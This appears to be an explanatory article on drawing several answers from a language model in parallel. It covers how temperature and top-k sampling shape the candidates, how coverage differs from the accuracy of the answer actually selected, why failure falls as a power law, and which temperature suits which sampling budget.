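# Sampling several answers in parallel with different temperature and top-k settings

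## What it means to sample several candidates in parallel

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually word their answers differently each time they are given the same question, and sometimes one answer is right and another is wrong. Sampling several candidates in parallel uses this variation. Software runs the model several times on the same task, collects the complete answers, and then picks one of them or builds a new one from them. This leaves the model unchanged but takes extra computation each time it is used.

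Researchers count this as a form of test-time scaling, their name for spending more compute when a model answers instead of when it trains. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, separate parallel scaling from sequential scaling, in which each stage works on the result of the stage before, as when a model revises its own draft. Each complete answer in the parallel version is a candidate, and the number of candidates per task is the budget, n. (Many papers write k or K for this number, which invites confusion with the k of top-k.)

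Temperature and top-k control how much the candidates differ. Someone who draws eight candidates can give all eight the same settings or use low settings for some and high settings for others. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether varying the settings works better than using one well-chosen setting. Much of the conflict comes from what the settings do to the text and what each experiment counted as success.

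### One token at a time

Models handle text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the task and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which can have 100,000 entries. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next position, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

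The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps, only about 13% of runs would pick the most likely token every time. Because every later score depends on the text so far, one different word early in a solution can lead to a different method and a different final answer.

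The alternative is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. This removes the randomness, so there is no reason to run the model more than once.

### Temperature

Temperature, T, is a number that divides every score before softmax. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. For any other value there is a shortcut: raise each of the model's own probabilities to the power 1/T, then rescale so that they add up to one.

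Suppose only four next tokens are possible at a position, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. At T = 2 the power is one half, so the shortcut takes their square roots, which are 0.775, 0.500, 0.316 and 0.224. Dividing each root by their sum, 1.814, gives the last column below. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so squaring the probabilities and dividing by the sum of the squares gives the first column.

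| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. Token A is 12 times as likely as token D at T = 1, 144 times as likely at T = 0.5, and about 3.5 times as likely at T = 2. Software treats T = 0 as greedy decoding because the formula would divide by zero.

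Small shifts in probability at each position add up over a long answer. If D is a mistake that ruins the solution and a choice like this one comes up ten times, a candidate avoids D every time with probability about 94% at T = 0.5, 60% at T = 1 and 27% at T = 2. If instead the choice comes up once and D is the only way to the right answer, the chance that at least one of ten candidates picks D is about 6% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. Nobody knows beforehand whether a question is of the first kind, where high temperature hurts, or the second, where it helps.

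### Top-k

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely next tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2 in the example above, C and D drop to zero, and A and B rise to 0.71 and 0.29. Temperature never reorders the tokens, so A and B are kept at every temperature, but their probabilities change to 0.61 and 0.39 at T = 2. With k = 1, sampling is the same as greedy decoding at any temperature.

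*Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) describes an early use of top-k sampling, in a system that wrote short stories by drawing each word from the 10 most likely. They limited the choice because unrestricted sampling let in very unlikely words. The model wrote worse after such words, since its training had included no mistakes of that kind. Beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial texts, produced short, generic sentences. Fan and colleagues also tuned a temperature for each model, so the two settings have been used together since at least 2018.

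### From n candidates to one answer

The procedure runs in this order:

1. Draw n candidates from the model, all with one setting or with several.
2. Combine them, by voting, scoring or merging.
3. Return one answer.

The candidates are usually all generated with one setting. Evaluations commonly keep the same temperature across different models, tasks and ways of combining answers, which Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) call clearly suboptimal in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*. To get more varied candidates, people often change the temperature or the worked examples in the prompt, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). Since no run depends on another, all n can run at the same time, so the total compute grows with n but the waiting time need not.

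A majority vote, also called self-consistency, compares only the final answers and returns the most common one. It suits questions with a short answer that software can compare, such as a number. Scoring needs a verifier, which is anything that judges a candidate, such as unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly), a proof checker, a model trained to grade, or another language model. Returning the highest-scoring candidate is called best-of-n. In merging, a model reads several candidates and writes a new answer from them.

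Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, compared voting, merging and a scoring model on the same candidates. These came from search agents, models that look things up over many steps before they answer, run 16 times per question on three sets of hard research questions. A single run was right 59.7% of the time on average. A plain vote over the 16 reached 75.5%, the best of three merging methods 77.0%, and a small scoring model 78.6%. The team invented the scoring model, so its lead calls for some caution. Even so, going from one run to 16 added about 16 points, while the choice of method made a difference of about three.

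### Where the parts came from

Temperature is much older than language models of this kind, and is usually cited to a 1985 paper on Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network. The practice of giving a system a fixed number of tries came from research on generating code. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turned pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a program, into working code. Its single best translation passed the tests 25.6% of the time, and searching through alternatives, with up to 100 compilations allowed, raised that to 44.7%. The search was guided, unlike independent sampling, but work on sampling adopted the same measure, success within a fixed number of attempts.

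Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made that measure standard under the name pass@k. They introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code, and 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's attempts passed its tests.

Later that year, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, worked on school maths problems, which have no unit tests, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For a new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and a verifier slightly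 outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, then showed that the second model was optional. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions, and took the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM, at T = 0.7 and k = 40, accuracy on the same kind of school maths problems rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. In one of their examples, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding left out the last 15 miles and gave 40 miles as the distance between the stops, while two sampled solutions, worded differently, both reached the correct answer of 25.

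### Coverage and selected accuracy

There are two ways to measure the benefit of sampling n candidates. Coverage, or pass@n, is the share of tasks on which at least one candidate is correct. Selected accuracy is the share of tasks on which the single answer returned to the user is correct. Coverage is the accuracy the user would get if a correct candidate were always recognised.

In the bike trip example, a higher temperature can improve coverage without changing the result of the vote. Suppose five candidates at a low temperature all end in 40, and five more at a higher temperature end in 40, 40, 40, 25 and 15. Coverage goes from failure to success because one candidate now has the correct answer, 25, but the vote still returns 40.

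Measuring coverage takes some care. Chen and colleagues draw more candidates than they need, N of them, and count the c correct ones. Then they compute the chance that n candidates picked from the N include at least one correct one:

pass@n = 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 candidates, 2 of them correct, and n = 3, 56 of the 120 possible trios contain no correct candidate, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. The score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/N)ⁿ, which gives 0.49 here, is biased.

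Several teams have reported both coverage and the selector's accuracy for the same candidates. Chen and colleagues did so on their Python problems with a crude selector, which returned the candidate whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition maths problems from a small Llama model, then tried selecting by vote and with trained scorers. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 solutions to each of 500 competition maths problems from an even smaller Llama and selected by vote. In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 500 real bug reports. Each run wrote a fix and its own tests, and the selector ran every fix against the tests from all the runs.

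| Study | n | One candidate | Coverage | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 37.7% | 77.5% | 44.5% |
| Brown and colleagues | 10,000 | 27% | 98.4% | 41.4% |
| Bay and Yearick | 256 | 27% | 88% | 45% |
| Bahrami and colleagues | 8 | 67.7% | 81.6% | 74.8% |

(Bay and Yearick calculated the 27% for Brown and colleagues from the published logs.) In every row, the returned answer is correct more often than a single candidate but falls short of coverage, by more than 50 points for Brown and colleagues. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raised their coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, while selected accuracy rose from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. According to Bay and Yearick, voting stalls because the model's most common answer is wrong on many problems, and more votes only make that answer more likely to be selected.

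Coverage and selected accuracy are equal when the verifier is exact. A proof checker, for example, accepts a correct formal proof and rejects a flawed one. Code often has no exact verifier. Brown and colleagues raised the share of GitHub issues their model solved from 15.9% with one candidate to 56% with 250, but they judged candidates by the benchmark's unit tests, and a programmer with a new bug seldom has tests that already capture the fix. Bahrami and colleagues barred their selector from the benchmark's tests for that reason, so their 74.8% is closer to what a user would see.

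Voting and scoring return one of the existing candidates, so their selected accuracy cannot exceed coverage. Selected accuracy equals coverage multiplied by the share of covered tasks on which the selector picks a correct candidate. Merging can in principle exceed coverage, because a model might combine several flawed answers into a correct one.

Disputes about temperature often arise because experimenters report different metrics. An extra candidate can never lower coverage, however bad it is, but it can lower selected accuracy by adding a vote for a wrong answer or by being wrongly chosen by the verifier. High or varied temperatures therefore tend to look better in experiments that measure coverage than in those that measure a vote, and Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for coverage rises with the budget.

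The bug-fixing agent ran eight times on each bug with the same configuration, changing only the random seed, and produced an average of just 5.6 distinct fixes per bug. All eight runs solved 234 of the 500 bugs, and none solved 92. Selection mattered only for the other 174, and the selector chose a wrong fix for 34 of them. A perfect selector would solve those 34, but solving any of the 92 would require different candidates.

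## Why extra candidates raise the chance of a correct one

### One question

Suppose a model gets a particular question right in a share p of its attempts. A single candidate then fails with probability 1 − p. If the software draws n candidates separately, with fresh random numbers each time, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Coverage for this question is the chance that at least one succeeds:

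1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being correct, ten candidates give a 65% chance of at least one correct answer, and 22 give a 90% chance. Each additional candidate cuts the remaining chance of failure by a tenth, so that chance falls exponentially, and another 22 candidates reduce it from 10% to 1%.

When p is small, drawing 1/p candidates gives coverage of about 63% (1 − 1/e), whatever the value of p. That makes 1/p a convenient measure of a question's hardness, so a question with p = 0.01 has a hardness of 100.

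### Many questions of unequal difficulty

The success rate p differs from question to question, so a benchmark's coverage is the average of the formula over all its questions. Averaging the success rates first and putting the mean into the formula overstates coverage.

Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance of being correct on half of a benchmark's questions and a 1% chance on the other half. Using the mean success rate of 25.5% for every question gives an estimated coverage of 1 − 0.745¹⁰, or 95%, with ten candidates. But ten candidates solve 99.9% of the easy questions and 9.6% of the hard ones, so the true coverage is 55%.

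| n | Easy questions (p = 0.5) | Hard questions (p = 0.01) | True coverage | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 2% | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 55% | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The shortcut overestimates the benefit of an extra candidate because that candidate only helps on questions that every earlier one failed, and those are mostly hard. In this example, a question that ten candidates have failed is 99.9% likely to be hard, so the eleventh has about a 1% chance of solving it, while the shortcut gives 25.5%.

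The same holds for any mix of questions. The curve of the failure chance (1 − p)ⁿ against p lies below the straight line joining any two of its points. Averaging two questions' failure chances gives a point on the line, while using their mean success rate gives the point on the curve directly below it. True failure is therefore at least as high as the shortcut's estimate, and true coverage is no higher than the shortcut's estimate. Bay and Yearick prove this in general and show that the gap widens as the questions become more unequal. For n above 1, the two figures agree only when every question has the same p.

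Assuming that a candidate has the same chance p of being correct on every problem causes a large error on real data. Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama model on competition maths problems, where p averaged 0.27. If p were 0.27 for every problem, 20 candidates each would solve 99.8% of them, but 100 candidates each solved only 82.9%.

### Independent candidates that look alike

Candidates sampled at one fixed setting do not influence one another, even though ten candidates for one question often repeat the same wrong answer. They repeat it because the model has fixed odds over the possible final answers, and each candidate is drawn separately from those odds. If the model answers 40 with probability 0.7, 25 with probability 0.2 and 15 with probability 0.1, two independent candidates will agree 54% of the time.

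Bay and Yearick used logs released by Beeching and colleagues to compare five separate sessions of 256 candidates for each of 500 maths problems. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions little more than chance would produce, as expected if candidates are independent. But the 256 answers to a typical problem were only about as varied as 13 equally common answers would be.

The coverage formula needs no correction for repetition, because p already reflects how often the model gives a wrong answer. Repetition matters more for voting, where accuracy can stop improving while coverage rises.

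Across a whole benchmark, two candidates for the same question tend to succeed or fail together because they face the same difficulty. Bay and Yearick put this correlation at 0.4 to 0.6 in the logs of Brown and colleagues. They calculate that 10,000 candidates per question estimate a model's average accuracy on a benchmark no better than about two independent ones would. Adding questions is therefore a better way to measure a model than adding candidates, but extra candidates can still help someone trying to solve one question, since even the ten-thousandth may be the first correct one.

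### Ten thousand tries per question

Much of the evidence on large numbers of samples comes from 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues, whose public logs several later teams have reanalysed. They gave two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, 10,000 tries at each problem in four sets covering school maths, competition maths, formal proofs and competitive programming. A fifth set, bug reports from GitHub, needed longer inputs than the Llama models could take, so they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and stopped at 250 tries. All candidates came from the same prompt and settings, and varied only because the temperature was positive.

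With one try each, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat all three models on every task, but all three passed its single-try score when given enough tries. The weakest models made the largest relative gains. Google's small Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% of the programming problems with one candidate to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition maths. The maths problems counted as solved when the final answer matched, so some of those successes may have been lucky guesses. However, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's correct solutions to school maths problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them.

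Several tries with one model could also cost less than a single try with another. At 2024 prices, five tries with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the GitHub issues for $10.80 in total. One try solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Brown and colleagues also found that the formula coverage ≈ exp(a·nᵇ) fitted well for most models and tasks, with negative values of a and b chosen for each case. The fit was poor on the formal proofs. Under this formula, the negative logarithm of coverage shrinks as a power of n, and when coverage is high, it nearly equals the share of questions still unsolved.

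### Why failure often falls as a power law

This power law was puzzling because, according to the formula for one question, the failure rate should fall exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the logs for 128 competition maths problems and 159 jailbreak prompts, one at a time. Jailbreak prompts are attempts to make a model produce harmful content, and they counted as successes when the attack worked. The failure rate did fall exponentially on each problem and each prompt, and the power law appeared only when the results were averaged.

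The failures that remain after many candidates come mostly from questions with a very small p, where p is the chance that a single candidate is correct. After n candidates, the model has solved nearly every question with p well above 1/n and hardly any with p well below it, so the share still unsolved is roughly the share of questions with p below 1/n. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/n, the failure rate does too.

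To make this exact, suppose that near p = 0 the density of questions is C·p^(b−1), with C and b positive constants. (This b is positive, unlike the one in the fitted formula.) Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Average the failure chance over all questions and substitute z = pn:

failure = ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ · C·p^(b−1) dp = C·n^(−b) · ∫ (1 − z/n)ⁿ · z^(b−1) dz

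For large n, (1 − z/n)ⁿ approaches e^(−z), and the last integral approaches a constant, Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function. Average failure is then about C·Γ(b)·n^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the converse also holds under mild conditions. If average failure follows a power law, the distribution of success rates must have this shape near zero.

In the simplest case, b = 1, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected fraction of questions left unsolved after n candidates is then exactly 1/(n + 1), which is 10% for 9 candidates and 1% for 99. If every question instead had the mean success rate of 0.5, ten candidates would leave only about 0.1% unsolved.

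The exponent b determines how many more candidates it takes to halve the unsolved share. The number must grow by a factor of 2^(1/b), which is 2 at b = 1, 4 at b = 0.5 and 16 at b = 0.25.

But when one team tried to jailbreak a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every prompt worked within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible cases to slow the fall in the average failure rate. They suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers like to report striking patterns.

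Slowing returns also affect how to divide tries among many questions. Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to give each unsolved question one try, drop those that pass, and repeat, than to keep trying one question until a candidate passes. No other way of dividing independent tries solves more questions, whatever the mix of difficulty, provided a verifier can tell which answers passed. They also show that when b is below 1, which earlier measurements suggest is the usual case, the number of questions solved by staying on each one until it passes grows more slowly than the number of tries, because a few very hard questions use up the budget. In the half-easy, half-hard example, a try has a 25.5% chance of success on a fresh question and about a 1% chance on one that has failed ten times.

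### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

Generating 10,000 candidates per question takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to predict coverage at large n from a small experiment. Brown's 2025 thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, extends the 2024 work. Brown used the fitted formula to predict coverage at 10,000 candidates from 1,000, with an average error of 3.84%.

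Smaller experiments are less reliable for predicting coverage with many candidates. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual method, which fits a straight line to the coverage figures on logarithmic axes. The figures all come from the same candidates, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The true curve may also combine a large part that shrinks quickly with a small part that shrinks slowly, and a small experiment shows only the large part. Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each question. They also draw more candidates for the questions that look hardest. Their forecasts came closer than the usual method's to the coverage measured with 10,000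 candidates per question.

Even a good fit depends on its assumption, because results from n candidates per question generally cannot determine coverage beyond n, however many questions the benchmark has. Singh and Singh (2026) prove this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. For instance, they construct a small set of success rates that gives exactly the same results at n = 64 as rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Beyond 64 candidates the two diverge, because failure falls as a power law for the evenly spread rates and eventually exponentially for the small set.

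They then examined the problem in four sets of logs from Brown and colleagues. With 16 candidates per question, they could only narrow the failure rate at 1,000 candidates to a range. The top of that range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the bottom, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 candidates, the range shrank almost to a single value on school maths and to about 3% on competition maths. A coverage figure for more candidates than anyone drew is therefore a forecast, and its accuracy depends on how the hard questions are distributed.

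### Eight tries from a small model against one from a large model

In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) asked whether several tries from a small model could replace one try from a large one. They compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of programming models, on four sets of coding tasks. They drew 50 candidates per task at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%. From these candidates, they calculated the expected result for smaller numbers of tries.

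The verifier was a set of tests that a user could plausibly have. Software ran every candidate on these visible tests and returned the one with the highest average token log-probability among those that passed. If none passed, it returned the one with the highest average of all the candidates. The returned program counted as correct if it passed a separate set of hidden tests.

| Benchmark | Tasks | 7B, one try | 7B, eight tries | 32B, one try | Coverage at n = 50, 7B | Coverage at n = 50, 32B |
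|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 378 | 69.6% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 82.6% | 89.4% | 85.1% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 1,034 | 47.9% | 62.7% | 56.6% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 16.3% | 27.5% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 42.9% |

With eight tries, the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model beat the 32B model's single try on HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench and tied with it on the other two benchmarks. The 0.4-point lead on LiveCodeBench is less than one task. The coverage columns explain most of these results. On the first three benchmarks, the two models solve almost the same share of tasks within 50 tries, but the 7B model has a lower p on many tasks, and extra tries make up for that. On LiveCodeBench, the 32B model solves some tasks that the 7B model never solved in 50 tries.

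Compressing a model has a similar effect. Galanti and colleagues stored the parameters of a newer 27B Qwen model at about one bit each instead of 16. Single-try accuracy dropped by 2.2 to 8.3 points across the four benchmarks, but coverage at 50 candidates changed by at most 1.5 points. Two to four tries were enough to recover the lost accuracy.

The comparison, however, gives the large model only one try. When both models had 50 tries and the same verifier, the 32B model led on every benchmark except HumanEval+. The small model's advantage is practical. It needs about a quarter of the memory, and on an Nvidia data-centre chip its eight parallel tries finished 1.3 to 5.9 times faster than the large model's one. Its performance also depends on good tests. When a compressed 7B model had to write its own, its eight tries scored 1.1 to 3.9 points below the 32B model's single try.

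According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems, in 2026. Ten runs of the standard GPT-5.4 also reached 38%, counting a problem as solved if any run got it right, though a user would still have had to identify the correct run.

### Questions that extra candidates never solve

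If p = 0, the formula gives a coverage of zero for every n, so the coverage of a benchmark can never exceed the share of questions with p above zero. A model that samples without any cut-off gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited tries it would eventually answer every question correctly. In practice, a question with p = 10⁻¹² is still out of reach.

Experiments cannot distinguish a problem the model can never solve from one it solves very rarely. Singh and Singh counted 87 of 140 competitive programming problems that the 70B Llama model failed in all 10,000 tries. A problem with p = 0.0003 would still produce 10,000 straight failures about 5% of the time, so some of the 87 may be solvable. All eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested scored zero on the same kind of problem. Even with 500 candidates per task, Galanti and colleagues found no correct program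 for 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that over 32 runs of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, coverage of FrontierMath grew more slowly than the logarithm of n and appeared to level off below 50%.

A success rate of zero does not always mean that the model can't solve the task, because the rate p also depends on the prompt, the sampling settings, the length limit and the grading software. On LiveCodeBench, the 27B Qwen model put its code in the format the grader expected only about a quarter of the time. For 93 of the 175 tasks it never did so in 50 tries, so the grader rejected every candidate. Brown and colleagues found that the tests in their programming benchmark rejected known correct solutions for 35 of the 122 problems they could check.

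Sampling settings can also rule out the right answer. In the earlier example with four possible tokens, a top-k of 2 removes token D, so a question that can only be solved through D has p = 0 at every temperature.

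## How temperature changes the candidates, and which temperature suits which budget

Coverage on one question depends only on the budget n and on p, the chance that a single candidate is correct. Temperature affects coverage by changing p, raising it on some questions and lowering it on others. A question's temperature profile is the curve of its p against temperature.

### What one token can do to a long answer

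Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, measured how much a single sampled token can harm an answer. They collected 100 school maths answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had got right with greedy decoding, and found the positions where the most likely next token was a whole number. At each position, they replaced the greedy token with sampled ones, let the model finish greedily, and checked the final answer. In one case, the model was adding up the cost of some sports gear and had reached the price of the cleats. The greedy token, 20, led to the correct total of 115. The token 30 led the model to write "30 − 20 = 10" and give a total of 105.

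The dangerous positions tended to be those where the model spread its probability over several tokens, and a higher temperature changes the outcome most easily there. A correct solution has to get through all of these positions, so the extra risk from a higher temperature compounds over the answer.

### When a higher temperature helps

On that reasoning the best temperature would always be zero. But greedy decoding gets some questions wrong every time, and then only randomness can produce a correct candidate. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, gives an exact rule for a simplified case in which temperature acts on whole answers instead of on single tokens. Give each possible answer y a score s(y), the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, and let its probability at temperature T be proportional to exp(s(y)/T). Differentiating the logarithm of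 that probability gives the average score minus s(y), divided by T². Averaging this over the correct answers gives

(1/p) · dp/dT = (average score of all answers − average score of correct answers) / T²

where both averages use the probabilities at temperature T. More heat therefore helps as long as the correct answers score below the model's average, and hurts once they score above it.

The correct answer to a variation on the bike trip question is 25. Suppose that at T = 1 the model answers 40 with probability 0.7, the correct 25 with probability 0.2, and each of 100 other wrong numbers with probability 0.001.

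| T | 40 | 25 (correct) | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 1.1 | 63.3% | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| 1.5 | 37.0% | 16.1% | 46.9% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 10.1% | 71.1% |

At low temperatures, the most likely answer, 40, leaves little probability for the correct answer, 25. Raising the temperature takes probability away from 40, and at first much of it goes to 25. Above about T = 1.1, the other wrong answers together gain probability faster than 25 because there are so many of them. If 40 had been correct, raising the temperature would only have made the correct answer less likely.

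Real software applies temperature token by token. Jeong derives a similar rule for that case, but the strays dominate sooner. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) trains models to imitate a temperature applied to whole answers. Those models never wrote mostly nonsense, even at very high settings, while ordinary token-level temperature produced nonsense when raised far enough.

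### Measured temperature profiles

Real profiles have the two shapes shown in the table's columns for 40 and 25. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) ran four open models (Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B) on three benchmarks. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench (programming problems with unit tests), MATH-500 (competition maths problems), and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what the characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs). The researchers typically drew 1,500 candidates per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, and about 10,000 per temperature for the harder programming problems. The sampling took around 14,000 GPU hours.

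Nearly every profile either starts at 1 at T = 0 and falls towards zero, or starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls. Profiles start at 1 or 0 because greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so it is always right or always wrong. They fall because the output is close to random at very high temperatures. Many profiles of the second kind peak just above T = 0. These usually belong to easy questions, where a little randomness is enough to avoid the mistake that greedy decoding makes.

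The results look this neat partly because Orly and colleagues fitted a smooth curve with a single peak to each question's results. They report that very few questions departed from this pattern, and that most of the departures were too small to distinguish from chance. They also excluded every question whose fitted success rate stayed below 0.1% at all temperatures, because so few successes cannot determine the shape of a curve. The profiles of the hardest questions are therefore unknown.

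The estimate of a question's hardness as 1/p is accurate only when p is small, so Orly and colleagues use the exact formula

H = −1 / ln(1 − p)

with p taken at the question's best temperature. At p = 0.5 it gives 1.4, where 1/p would give 2.

Harder questions mostly had higher best temperatures. Excluding questions that peaked near zero, Mistral's average best temperature on MATH-500 rose from 0.49 at the easy end to 0.70 at the hard end. It also rose for GPT-OSS, from 0.74 to 0.90, and for Qwen3-0.6B, from 0.61 to 0.85, but it fell for Qwen3-8B, from 1.14 to 0.99.

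The range of temperatures that work well is also narrower for harder questions. Orly and colleagues call a temperature efficient for a question if p at that temperature is at least half of its best value. On MATH-500, each tenfold increase in hardness narrowed the efficient range by about 0.39 for Qwen3-8B but by only 0.05 for Mistral. Whether several temperatures can beat one depends on how much the efficient ranges of different questions overlap.

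### For one question, the budget does not matter

For a given question, the temperature that is best for one candidate is also best for a thousand. If temperature A gives a higher p than temperature B, the chance of failure, 1 − p, is lower at A, so (1 − p)ⁿ is also lower and coverage is higher for any n. In the bike example, one candidate gives 20.3% coverage at T = 1.1 and 7.5% at T = 0.5, and ten candidates give 90% and 54%.

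Jeong states this as a proposition and credits it to Slocum and colleagues. The proposition assumes independent candidates, one temperature for all of them and a verifier that never makes mistakes, so it does not apply to majority voting.

It follows from this proof that more diverse samples help on a single question only if they raise p. If p is lower at a temperature of 0.8 than at 0.2, 100 varied candidates at 0.8 do worse than 100 repetitive ones at 0.2. This undermines a popular explanation for a result from Chen and colleagues, who found that the best temperature for a Codex model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 with one candidate and 0.8 with 100. They attributed the rise to the greater diversity of samples at high temperatures. A benchmark's best temperature can change with the number of candidates only because its questions have different best temperatures and the number of candidates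 changes how much each question counts.

### Why the best temperature for a benchmark usually rises

Let p be the chance that one candidate answers a question correctly, and coverage the chance that at least one of n candidates does. When a small change in temperature shifts p, coverage shifts by about n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much. With one candidate, this multiplier is 1 for every question. With ten, it is about 0.003 for an easy question with p = 0.6 and about 3.9 for a hard one with p = 0.1. Suppose a new temperature lowers p by one percentage point on the easy question and raises it by one point on the hard one. At n = 1, average coverage across the two questions doesn't change. At n = 10, coverage rises by nearly four points on the hard question and barely falls on the easy one, which ten candidates would almost certainly solve at either temperature.

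Jeong works through an example with two equally large groups of questions and temperatures between 0 and 1. On the easy questions p = 0.60 − 0.30T, and on the hard ones p = 0.25 + 0.15T. Heat costs the easy group twice as much as it gives the hard group. The share of questions left unsolved after n candidates is

½(0.40 + 0.30T)ⁿ + ½(0.75 − 0.15T)ⁿ

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest point:

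(0.75 − 0.15T) / (0.40 + 0.30T) = 2^(1/(n−1))

At n = 3 the right-hand side is √2, or 1.414. Multiplying out gives 0.75 − 0.566 = (0.15 + 0.424)T, so T = 0.32. At n = 2 the right-hand side is 2 and the solution is slightly negative, so the best allowed temperature is 0. The best temperature is also 0 at n = 1, where raising it only lowers the average.

| n | Best T | Coverage at best T | Coverage at T = 0 |
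|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 90.5% | 87.6% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 99.0% | 97.2% |

As n grows, the best temperature approaches 0.78, where both groups have the same p. With a very large budget, nearly all remaining failures come from whichever group is harder, so the best temperature is the one that makes the harder group as easy as possible.

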